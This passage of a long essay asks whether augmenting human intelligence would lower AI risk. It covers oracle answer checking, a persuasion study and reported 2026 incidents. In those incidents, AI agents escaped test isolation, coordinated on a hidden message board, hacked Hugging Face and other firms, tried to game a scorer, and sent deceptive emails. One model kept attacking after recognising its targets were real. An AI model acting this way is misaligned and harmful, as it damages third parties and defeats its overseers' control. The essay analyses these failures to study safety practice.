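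People are checking those proofs slowly. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his own field and thought only seven were relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. Another mathematician, writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), described a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

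More intelligent mathematicians would presumably get through the unverified papers faster and understand more of the obscure ones. Intelligence matters much less with a Lean proof, because an ordinary student who runs the program gets the same result as a genius. In terms of the earlier formula, Lean brings the rate of false acceptance close to zero for everyone.

However, a person still has to confirm that the computer checked the right thing. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper.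 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Still, the computer had not checked the argument in the paper, and it took experts to notice.

Able people can also misunderstand a good answer. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A website listed the problems as "open", which the researchers took to mean that nobody had solved them. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The researchers could have avoided this mistake by emailing Bloom,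 without being any more intelligent.

### Why safety advice is harder to check

Suppose a developer asks an oracle whether a new AI design is safe and gets back a long, careful argument that it is. Nobody can translate the argument into Lean, because there is no agreed formal definition of "safe" and the premises are about how the system will behave in situations nobody has seen. A computer could check a proof about a mathematical model of the system, but somebody would still have to judge whether the model was accurate. The developer could also test the argument by running the system, but that is too dangerous if a failure would leave no chance to try again.

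The lack of a check also affects training. Developers can train an AI to prove theorems by rewarding it for proofs that pass a check. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that developers have no ground truth to train on for alignment. They could reward answers that human judges approve of, but an AI trained this way would learn to produce convincing answers, which would be correct only to the extent that the judges could tell right answers from wrong ones. More intelligent judges would therefore improve the oracle as well as catch more of its mistakes. This may be the best argument for augmentation in the oracle case, although it would apply only to errors that the judges could recognise.

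A developer can rely on an oracle more safely for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the oracle identifies a message that makes another AI reveal a password, the developer can test the answer by sending the message. But if the oracle says that no such message exists, the developer cannot try every possible message to check. A more capable developer would be better at turning vague questions into ones with checkable answers. Even so, whoever approves a design has to conclude that no serious fault remains, and no list of faults can establish that.

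### Answers that persuade

An answer can also cause an accident by being more convincing than it should be. The best evidence on how persuasive AI has become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. It reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The experts competed with the AI to persuade ordinary adults recruited online.

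In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a non-political chat, and did not tell them whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

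| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

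In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. This is closer to persuading people to act against their own financial interest, though giving away part of a £1 bonus hardly harms them.

The AI was more persuasive mainly because it wrote more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The average number of checkable factual claims accounted for about 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness between the groups they compared. Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Participants'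 sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

Skill, preparation and money did not enable people to argue as persuasively as the AI. The experiments do not show how easily the AI could have persuaded the debaters themselves, and they did not test whether intelligence makes readers harder to persuade. The closest evidence concerns participants' knowledge of the issue. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among those who knew more and 7.0 points among those who knew less. The difference is small, and a lead over human persuaders does not measure how well participants resisted the AI.

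A more intelligent reader would probably notice contradictions and weak arguments more often. But the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds. A reader who needs two minutes to check a claim could check seven during a conversation, and a reader who is twice as fast could check 14, still fewer than half. Either reader would do better to end the conversation and spend a day checking. A laboratory could require everyone to do this, or limit its question-answering AI to short, slow answers, without augmenting anybody.

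Intelligence may help even less when the oracle gives an answer the reader wants to hear. Stanovich found that intelligent people favour their own side about as much as others do, so an argument for launching a product on time might persuade a brilliant executive as easily as an average one.

The experiments have limits as a guide to oracles. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, which an oracle's owners would not do. However, an oracle trained on human approval could learn to persuade without being told to, and researchers have found that advanced models sometimes evade human oversight. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about a laboratory that consults an oracle every day and acts on its answers the same day.

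### Correct answers to badly chosen questions

Some answers would be dangerous because they are correct. Suppose a mathematician asks a question-answering AI for a fast way to factorise very large numbers. The method's results would be easy to check by multiplying the factors together. But much of the encryption that protects bank payments is secure only because nobody has such a method, so publishing it could do enormous damage.

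A question can also leave out something the person asking cares about. A minister might ask which new rule would most quickly reduce the number of reported AI incidents, and the correct answer might be a rule that makes incidents harder to report. In both examples, a more intelligent person would be more likely to see the problem before asking, or to ask about side effects before acting. This is an advantage because no proof checker can detect that someone has asked the wrong question.

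Foresight depends on knowledge as well as intelligence. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test did not expect lithium-7 to add to the explosion, and someone who questions an AI can overlook an unknown effect in the same way. Greater intelligence also wouldn't change what people want to know. A laboratory that asks how to train its next model at a tenth of the cost would get an answer it could easily test and would want to use, even if this sped up the race towards systems that nobody can control. Another laboratory could ask the same question even if the first decided not to.

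People may not always choose the questions, either. Several mathematicians suspected that the model itself had posed some of the problems in the October release, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question from *Scientific American* about this, Infobae reports. If oracles start to suggest their own questions, people will have to judge whether each one is safe to pursue, often in fields they understand less well than the oracle does.

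Laboratories can also review an answer before they release it. In October OpenAI said its model had made progress on another famous problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be sure the proof is correct, but a similar one could judge whether an answer was safe to publish. However, Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians say secrecy makes needless errors more likely.

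### The gap between reader and system

When readers have to depend on their own judgement, their ability relative to the oracle's matters more than their absolute intelligence. Chess ratings similarly predict the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings, so a strong player facing a much stronger one does worse than a beginner facing another beginner.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that we could rate readers and oracles on one scale. A reader sees through half of an oracle's misleading answers when the two are level, and the odds of seeing through an answer halve for every 10 points by which the oracle leads:

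odds of seeing through an answer = 2^((reader − oracle)/10)

An ordinary reader has a rating of 100, and augmentation adds 40 points once. The oracle starts at 100 and gains 20 points a year.

| Year | Oracle's rating | Ordinary reader (100) sees through | Augmented reader (140) sees through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 94% |
| 1 | 120 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 140 | 6% | 50% |
| 3 | 160 | 2% | 20% |
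| 4 | 180 | 0.4% | 6% |

By year 4 the augmented reader sees through far fewer misleading answers than the ordinary reader did at the start. In every year, augmentation makes the reader's odds of seeing through a misleading answer 16 times what they would otherwise be, so it always helps, but it only delays the decline by two years. The delay equals the reader's gain divided by the oracle's annual improvement, so if the oracle gained 40 points a year, the delay would be only one year.

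The example ignores that a more capable oracle should make fewer honest mistakes. If 10 per cent of its answers are wrong in year 0 and the ordinary reader misses half of those errors, the reader accepts wrong answers 5 per cent of the time. If only 2 per cent are wrong in year 2 and the reader misses 94 per cent of those, that rate falls to about 1.9 per cent, so the reader is safer despite being much worse at catching errors. A growing gap is more dangerous when training has rewarded the oracle for convincing people, because greater ability can then make misleading answers harder to detect without making them rarer.

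The gap in persuasiveness may also grow more slowly than the gap in other abilities. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes an earlier study by Hackenburg's team, which found that an AI's persuasiveness depended more on how rich in facts its answers were than on the model's scale or how well it tailored its answers to the reader. If persuasion depends mostly on the number of facts in a message, a much more intelligent oracle might be only slightly more persuasive. But these studies used systems that researchers could control, and it isn't clear that the findings would hold for a system far more capable than any person.

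Owners could also stop the gap from growing by keeping the oracle's capability fixed. The augmented reader in the example would then keep detecting 94 per cent of misleading answers. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that AI development has to stop first, but an owner that stopped alone could fall behind its rivals.

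## Keeping control of AI that can do damage: the hacking incidents of 2026

The last of the commenter's four accidents, losing control of a narrow AI with destructive capability, now has real examples. In 2026, AI models broke into the computers of several organisations while developers were training or testing them, often to find out how well they could hack. These were general models, not narrow ones in the strict sense, since they can also write essays and do mathematics.

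People who build a system only for hacking know from the start that it is dangerous, but a general model can start causing trouble during ordinary work. In May an agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software) tried to get round OpenAI's network controls during a training exercise about filling in a spreadsheet. Recognising that a harmless task has become dangerous takes more thought than guarding a system already known to be dangerous. But many more people have to be careful, including everyone who writes a training exercise or runs an outside test. Augmenting one small team of experts would therefore protect less than the 2013 commenter may have imagined.

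### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on keeping the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got round both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private collections of code.

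Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were probably impossible, and they made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),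 most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, and the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had several warnings. On 12 May an agent left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Later that month one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security alert led the staff on call to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board, and they advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents overloaded the service. Staff investigating on 5 July found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI therefore rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

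Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the following day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate its agents. The next day its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

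### Tests with an open internet connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, it got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

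The three Claude models involved responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison because the models were doing different exercises.

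Irregular's tests also led to break-ins by models from other developers, including OpenAI. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an organisation it did not name, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account once it had all the facts. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July, but The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Google said that Gemini had stopped by itself each time, so the safety checks had worked and no announcement was needed, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

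Irregular traces all of these cases to a company name that its engineers made up for an exercise and that turned out to match a real internet domain, CTech reports. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic describes three different exercises and a matching name in only one of them. Claude also could not have reached a real company, whatever its name, if the internet connection had been closed.

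The UK government's AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model invented online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to real developers, according to The Record.

### What went wrong

The companies did not classify their mistakes by cause, so the grouping below is an interpretation. Some mistakes could go in more than one row.

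| Cause | Examples | What would probably have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| A danger nobody foresaw | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate found one another and pooled their work | Higher intelligence, or tests designed to reveal surprises |
| A known danger left unguarded | OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue on 27 June; Anthropic relied largely on one layer of protection | Better procedure |
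| A mistake in configuration or communication | Irregular's tests had an open connection; the leaders handling OpenAI's response in July did not know about the message board | Better procedure |
| Pressure of time or money | Anthropic produced training exercises faster than it could check them | Slower work |

Intelligence helps most against unforeseen dangers. To foresee this one before May, somebody at OpenAI would have had to imagine that agents working on separate tasks might use a service for installing software to leave each other messages. More staff with the same training could easily have missed this too, and slower work would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to consider the possibility.

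However, only the details of the danger were new. OpenAI had published research a decade earlier on models that cheat to earn rewards. Hugging Face wrote that the industry had been forecasting attacks by autonomous agents. Testing can also reveal weaknesses that nobody has imagined. Before the real test begins, Anthropic now asks outside testers to have a model try to escape from its test environment, under close supervision and without internet access. This lets people of ordinary ability find some flaws that only an exceptional person would have predicted.

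By late June, OpenAI's on-call staff had traced the alert to the right test and knew that its agents were communicating, so the message board was no longer an unforeseen danger. A more intelligent person might have asked what else the agents could do together and stopped the run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This is probably the clearest point in the 2026 incidents where better judgement could have prevented serious harm.

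A rule could have had the same effect. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Previously, a run continued unless somebody saw a good reason to stop it. The rule makes pausing the default, so an employee of average ability who is puzzled by an alert makes the safer choice. The remote controls at Los Alamos protected people in a similar way.

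Such a rule interrupts work, and greater intelligence could reduce the time lost. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory gets 100 severe alerts a month, of which 98 are false, and each pause lasts four hours. If staff can never clear an alert within 30 minutes, they lose 400 hours of work. If more able staff can clear half of the false alarms in time, they lose 204 hours. A company may be more willing to keep a rule that interrupts about half as much work. False alarms are a problem in practice too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false positives, which left those exercises in use for longer.

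The British test probably also belongs among the known dangers, since the testers opened the connection deliberately. Irregular argues that nobody can fully test a model's hacking ability without internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. If that is right, laboratories cannot simply ban connections, and somebody has to decide which tests justify the risk, which does take good judgement.

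A routine check of whether a computer can reach the internet should catch nearly all mistakes like Irregular's accidental connection, and nobody needs to be brilliant to do it. Anthropic now asks testers to check before every evaluation. Greater intelligence might still have helped a little, as the Swedish injury data suggest. But extra staff might have made things worse, because the mistake arose from a misunderstanding between two organisations, and with more people there are more chances for one to assume that another has checked.

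OpenAI's failure to pass on what it learned in May was also a communication problem. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand the significance of the message board, although colleagues had seen an agent using it more than a month before. They might have worked it out themselves if they had been more intelligent, but it would have been much easier for their colleagues to tell them.

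The best evidence of time pressure comes from Anthropic. By spring 2026 it was producing reinforcement learning exercises faster than its systems could check them. In April it stopped all changes to these exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. To test the effects of such flaws, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Anthropic suspects that flawed exercises contributed to the July incidents but has not established this.

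More staff, or more intelligent staff, would have helped to clear the backlog, provided that the company did not also use them to write more exercises. Suppose the company produces 120 exercises a week and checks 100, so the backlog grows by 20 a week. If augmentation doubles both numbers, the backlog grows by 40 a week. Stopping production for a month worked because checking continued. OpenAI may also have been hurrying when it restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, but its staff may simply have thought that they had fixed the problem. OpenAI does not say that it was hurrying, and no company has blamed a lack of money.

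Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own mistakes, and their explanations can change. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. A month later it still blamed operational security, but also identified two alignment problems: the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The outside researchers' investigation at OpenAI did not cover how the company had handled its earlier warnings. A company may find it easier to admit to a missing procedure than to bad judgement by senior people. If so, poor reasoning played a larger part than the published accounts suggest, and augmentation could have helped more.

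### Whether augmented people would have noticed sooner

The commenter also expected augmented people to notice trouble sooner and respond better. The discovery times show how much room there was for improvement.

| Event | Began | Who recognised it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' message board at OpenAI | 12 May | Leaders of OpenAI's response, after the alert on 19 July | About 10 weeks |
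| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 9 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | About 4 days |
| OpenAI's part in that intrusion | 9 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | 11 days |
| First break-in by Claude | April | Anthropic, by 24 July | About 3 months |
| Break-ins by Gemini | May | Irregular, which told developers in late July | 2 to 3 months |

The starting date for the intrusion comes from Hugging Face's timeline, which includes the agents' first actions against the company and is summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI dates the actual compromise from 11 July.

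Almost all of Anthropic's delay in finding the incidents came before it started looking. The company began its review on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests that day and had found all three incidents by the next. Even if the first break-in happened as late as 30 April, 84 days passed before the review and only one during it, so faster reviewers could have shortened the delay by at most about 1 per cent. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

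Anthropic looked when it did because OpenAI had published what happened at Hugging Face. A more intelligent person might have decided to look earlier, but prompt disclosure did more than anyone's insight to bring these cases to light. If somebody had found the April break-in within days and told every developer, Irregular might have closed the connection before Gemini reached it in May.

OpenAI's delay is better evidence for the commenter, because people there saw important signs at least three times. An exceptional investigator might have connected the agents' behaviour in May with the alert in June and the takeover in July. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) attributes the missed signs to gaps in monitoring and governance, and the investigator would have needed access to what each team knew. But some people are better than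 others at seeing that an odd detail matters, and there is no obvious reason augmentation would not help with this.

Anthropic had a success of this kind in February. Its staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to please whoever graded it, so they threw away three days of training and changed the exercises. Successes like this, and like the danger averted at Oak Ridge, attract less attention than accidents. Catching a fault during training is especially valuable because the fault can persist afterwards. OpenAI trained its research model while the message board was in use, and the model later built a new board after OpenAI had wiped the old one.

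Noticing a problem early helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight, having improved its monitoring after studying the incident. The warning would also have been much shorter than the two weeks OpenAI actually had after the alert on 27 June. The new system is an improvement mainly because OpenAI has also changed what staff must do when they receive an alert.

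Once agents are attacking, people have very little time to think. On 19 July the decisive alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and agents were still creating an administrator account for themselves at 16:48. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents posted an average of one message or file about every six seconds for five days. Even an augmented person could not have followed this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI to help detect the intrusion, and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The researchers who visited OpenAI also left much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

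Greater intelligence would therefore help less during an attack than beforehand, when people choose what to monitor and which events should stop a test automatically. OpenAI is now building tools that would end a test if on-call staff did not answer an alert quickly.

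## When augmentation is open to everyone, including AI developers

Models from at least four companies broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, so the chance of a serious accident depends on every developer, including the least careful. If augmentation became cheap and legal, all of these companies could hire augmented staff, and so could people who currently lack the ability to start an AI project. Augmentation might then make each project safer but increase the overall danger because there would be more projects.

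### Safer projects, but more of them

Suppose there are five projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that these risks are independent, so one project's success tells us nothing about the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Augmentation then halves each project's risk to 5 per cent, but it also allows seven more projects to reach the same stage. With 12 projects, the total risk is:

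1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

The break-even point is just over 10 projects. Ten projects at 5 per cent give a total risk of 40 per cent, slightly less than before augmentation, and eleven give 43 per cent. In general, if n projects each have a risk of p and augmentation reduces it to q, the total stays the same when the number of projects rises to:

m = n × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

When the risks are small, this is close to n × p/q, so halving the risk leaves room for about twice as many projects. Larger reductions leave room for many more:

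| Risk per project after augmentation | Number of projects that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10 |
| 2% | 26 |
| 1% | 52 |
| 0.1% | 527 |

It is easy to imagine 11 organisations building advanced AI, but hard to imagine 527. Open access is therefore most dangerous when augmentation is weak, because it might enable many more people to build advanced AI while making each only slightly more careful. Wei Dai's inverted U also implies this.

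Real projects' risks are not independent. If all the risk came from a flaw that every project shared, the projects would all fail or all succeed together, so their number would not matter and augmentation would reduce the total risk from 10 to 5 per cent. If about half of each project's risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total would rise slightly, from 27.5 per cent with the original five projects to 28.6 per cent with twelve augmented ones.

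The number of projects also matters less if the first successful AI can stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The risk that matters is then the winning project's, although having more competitors may push that project to take more risks, as in the race model.

Augmentation might not add any projects at first, because training the most advanced models takes far more money and computing power than most clever people can get. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes between research that scales up proven ideas in large data centres and speculative research that people can do on ordinary computers. He expects augmentation to speed up speculative research more directly, because it depends more on difficult new ideas. Speculative research is also harder to regulate, because a government can detect a data centre by its chips, heat and electricity use but cannot easily detect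 a few theorists exchanging ideas. The number of projects could stay the same for years and then jump if those theorists found a way to build powerful AI with a hundredth of the computing power.

### Why safety research might gain more

How much augmentation reduces each project's risk depends partly on whether it helps people more with making AI safe than with making it powerful. Bostrom has long argued for differential technological development, or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In a 2002 paper he listed intelligence augmentation among the technologies that reduce a wide range of risks.

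That list is not a reliable guide. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that it also included superintelligence, which few people would now call protective. Nielsen has also found that well-informed people disagree about brain-computer interfaces. Some think they are obviously protective because they might help people keep up with AI, while others think they are obviously dangerous because a company or government could use them to influence or dominate their users.

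Bostrom gave fuller reasons in *The strategic picture*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Like Benson-Tilsen, he thinks that controlling a superintelligence depends on foresight and theory, while people building one can learn from experiments. Time can therefore make up for a lack of intelligence more easily in building AI than in controlling it, so extra intelligence should help more with control. He adds that people need foresight even to see that control is a problem, so a more intelligent society would be more likely to make it a priority.

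Researchers may learn a lot from weaker systems, which is an objection to Bostrom's first reason as well as to Benson-Tilsen's version. Bostrom's second reason looks less convincing than it did in 2014 because, as Dai observed, almost none of the world's most intelligent people work on AI risk.

Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that good outcomes take more ideas to achieve than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deeply, and how to care for the patient afterwards. Making a pile of nuclear material melt down is also much easier than getting useful energy from it safely. Similarly, building a safe and powerful AI requires all the understanding needed to make it powerful and more, so a shortage of ideas hinders safe AI more than dangerous AI.

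This is a good reason to expect dangerous AI to come before safe AI, but it doesn't show that augmentation would reverse the order. Any powerful AI is very difficult to build, even a dangerous one, because nearly all possible computer programs do nothing useful. More intelligent people would also produce the ideas for a dangerous system sooner. If ideas of every kind came twice as fast, the gap between dangerous and safe AI would be half as long, but dangerous AI would still come first.

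Carl Shulman gave Muehlhauser the idea that augmentation would make designers' understanding matter more relative to hardware. Bostrom's chapter helps explain why this could improve safety. Faster computers reduce the skill people need to build a powerful AI, and they favour brute-force methods, such as generating huge numbers of candidate programs and keeping the best. Bostrom thinks these methods may produce less orderly systems that are harder to control. Augmented designers might instead build systems they understand in detail.

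However, a company with augmented staff and plenty of computing power could still use brute force, but more cleverly, and would be under pressure to do so if it worked faster. A small group might use its extra skill to make up for a lack of hardware, which could also increase the number of projects.

### Why capability research might gain more

Benson-Tilsen collects the opposing arguments in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. One of the most detailed is that making AI more capable is a different kind of problem from making it safe. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments, see what works and improve systems that already partly work. Their ideas combine easily, since a new training method may improve many different models. They also benefit from progress in computer hardware, mathematics and neuroscience, all of which augmentation would speed up.

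The essay argues that the most important problems in alignment mostly appear only in systems more capable than any that exist. A new idea is often a reason why some approach cannot work, and researchers have to understand most of these reasons before they know where to look. The essay compares this to P versus NP, the unsolved problem of whether every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have proved that several families of argument cannot settle it, and anyone who does not know these results will probably waste time on an attempt that cannot succeed.

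Capability research would then be easier to divide among many people. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows why this matters. If people can divide a share *a* of the work among *k* times as many researchers, while the rest takes as long as before, the work speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Suppose researchers can split 90 per cent of capability work among themselves, but only 40 per cent of alignment work. Ten times as many researchers would then make capability research 5.3 times as fast and alignment research only 1.6 times as fast. Nobody has measured the real shares, and many safety researchers would say that testing and monitoring today's models are easy to split.

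Augmentation would also make individual researchers better, which can speed up work that people cannot divide among themselves. Benson-Tilsen therefore suggests that alignment benefits most from additional extremely intelligent people, while capability research also benefits from additional moderately intelligent ones. Open access would increase both groups, but the extremely intelligent group would grow by a larger factor. If everyone gained 15 IQ points and IQ remained normally distributed, the share of people above 130 would be 7 times as large and the share above 160 about 43 times as large. If only one person in a hundred gained 15 points, the share above 130 would rise by about 6 per cent and the share above 160 by about 42 per cent.

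This favours alignment if the argument about its structure is correct. But the advantage matters only if the people above 160 choose to work on alignment, and capability research pays better and carries more prestige. Benson-Tilsen points out that people have kept joining large AI projects despite years of warnings. Augmented children might grow up to hear the same warnings and be offered the same salaries. The richest companies would also be best able to find and recruit these people.

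Augmentation could speed up AI development before any augmented person starts work. The people who lead AI development today might hurry because they expect augmented rivals to replace them or augmented regulators to stop them. A government might push ahead with AI because another country has an augmentation programme and will not share it.

Regulation would probably gain less from augmentation than research would. In 2026 the main obstacle to new rules was political opposition, not a shortage of proposals. Campaigners already know how to explain the dangers of AI to legislators, but doing so takes a lot of work. Legislators need time to understand the issue and negotiate, and most legislators now alive would never have strong augmentation. They also have other concerns, and companies with a financial interest in AI lobby them.

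Values may change slowly for similar reasons. An AI researcher who becomes convinced that the work is dangerous still has to decide what to give up, and may need months to act on the decision. Benson-Tilsen thinks persuading such a person depends partly on kinds of empathy that have little to do with IQ.

If research speeds up while regulation does not, control might fail suddenly. The essay compares this to tax evasion and the illegal copying of films and music. Authorities may contain such activities for years, until people find methods that spread faster than anyone can enforce the rules.

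Benson-Tilsen's general reply to such objections, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, is that if society leads many clever people into dangerous work, that is itself a hard problem, which more intelligence could help solve. This is true, but the same intelligence would speed up the dangerous work in the meantime. The reply succeeds only if people can fix the incentives before the extra research causes harm.

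### Faster and slower growth

Muehlhauser thought the effect of augmentation on the general pace of progress mattered more than most of these considerations. In 2013 he leaned towards the view that slower economic growth would improve the chance of building Friendly AI, though he disliked this conclusion. He took the view largely from Yudkowsky, who had argued that work on unfriendly AI is easier to divide among many people than work on Friendly AI, and gains more from computing power. If so, the faster growth Muehlhauser expected from augmentation would be bad for safety.

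In *The strategic picture*, Bostrom begins his own analysis with an imaginary device that speeds up literally everything. It would change nothing important, because every event would happen in the same order, just sooner. Augmentation matters because it would speed up some things more than others. The following figures are invented:

| Years until | Present pace | All research is twice as fast | Capability research is twice as fast and safety research three times |
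|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can build a dangerous AI | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Researchers know how to make it safe | 40 | 20 | 13 |
| A treaty can prevent people from building it | 25 | 25 | 25 |

At the present pace, the treaty is ready in time and has to hold for ten years until safety research catches up. If all research is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts only five years, but it begins ten years before the treaty is ready. The world is then less safe, even though safety research has sped up as much as capability research. If safety research is three times as fast while capability research is twice as fast, safety research finishes first and nobody needs the treaty. With these numbers, safety research finishes first only if its speedup factor is more than a third larger than that of capability research.

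Bostrom also distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, comes from being in a dangerous situation and grows the longer the situation lasts. A step risk comes from a transition and depends mostly on how well people have prepared for it. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, since running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Building a superintelligence may also be a step risk.

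If the state risk is r per year, the transition happens after T years and the step risk is s, then:

total risk = 1 − (1 − r)^T × (1 − s)

For example, suppose that waiting 30 years instead of 20 gives people time to reduce the step risk from 20 to 15 per cent. Waiting reduces the total risk from 21.6 to 17.5 per cent if the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year, but increases it from 34.6 to 37.1 per cent if the state risk is 1 per cent a year. Waiting increases the total risk whenever the state risk is above about 0.6 per cent a year.

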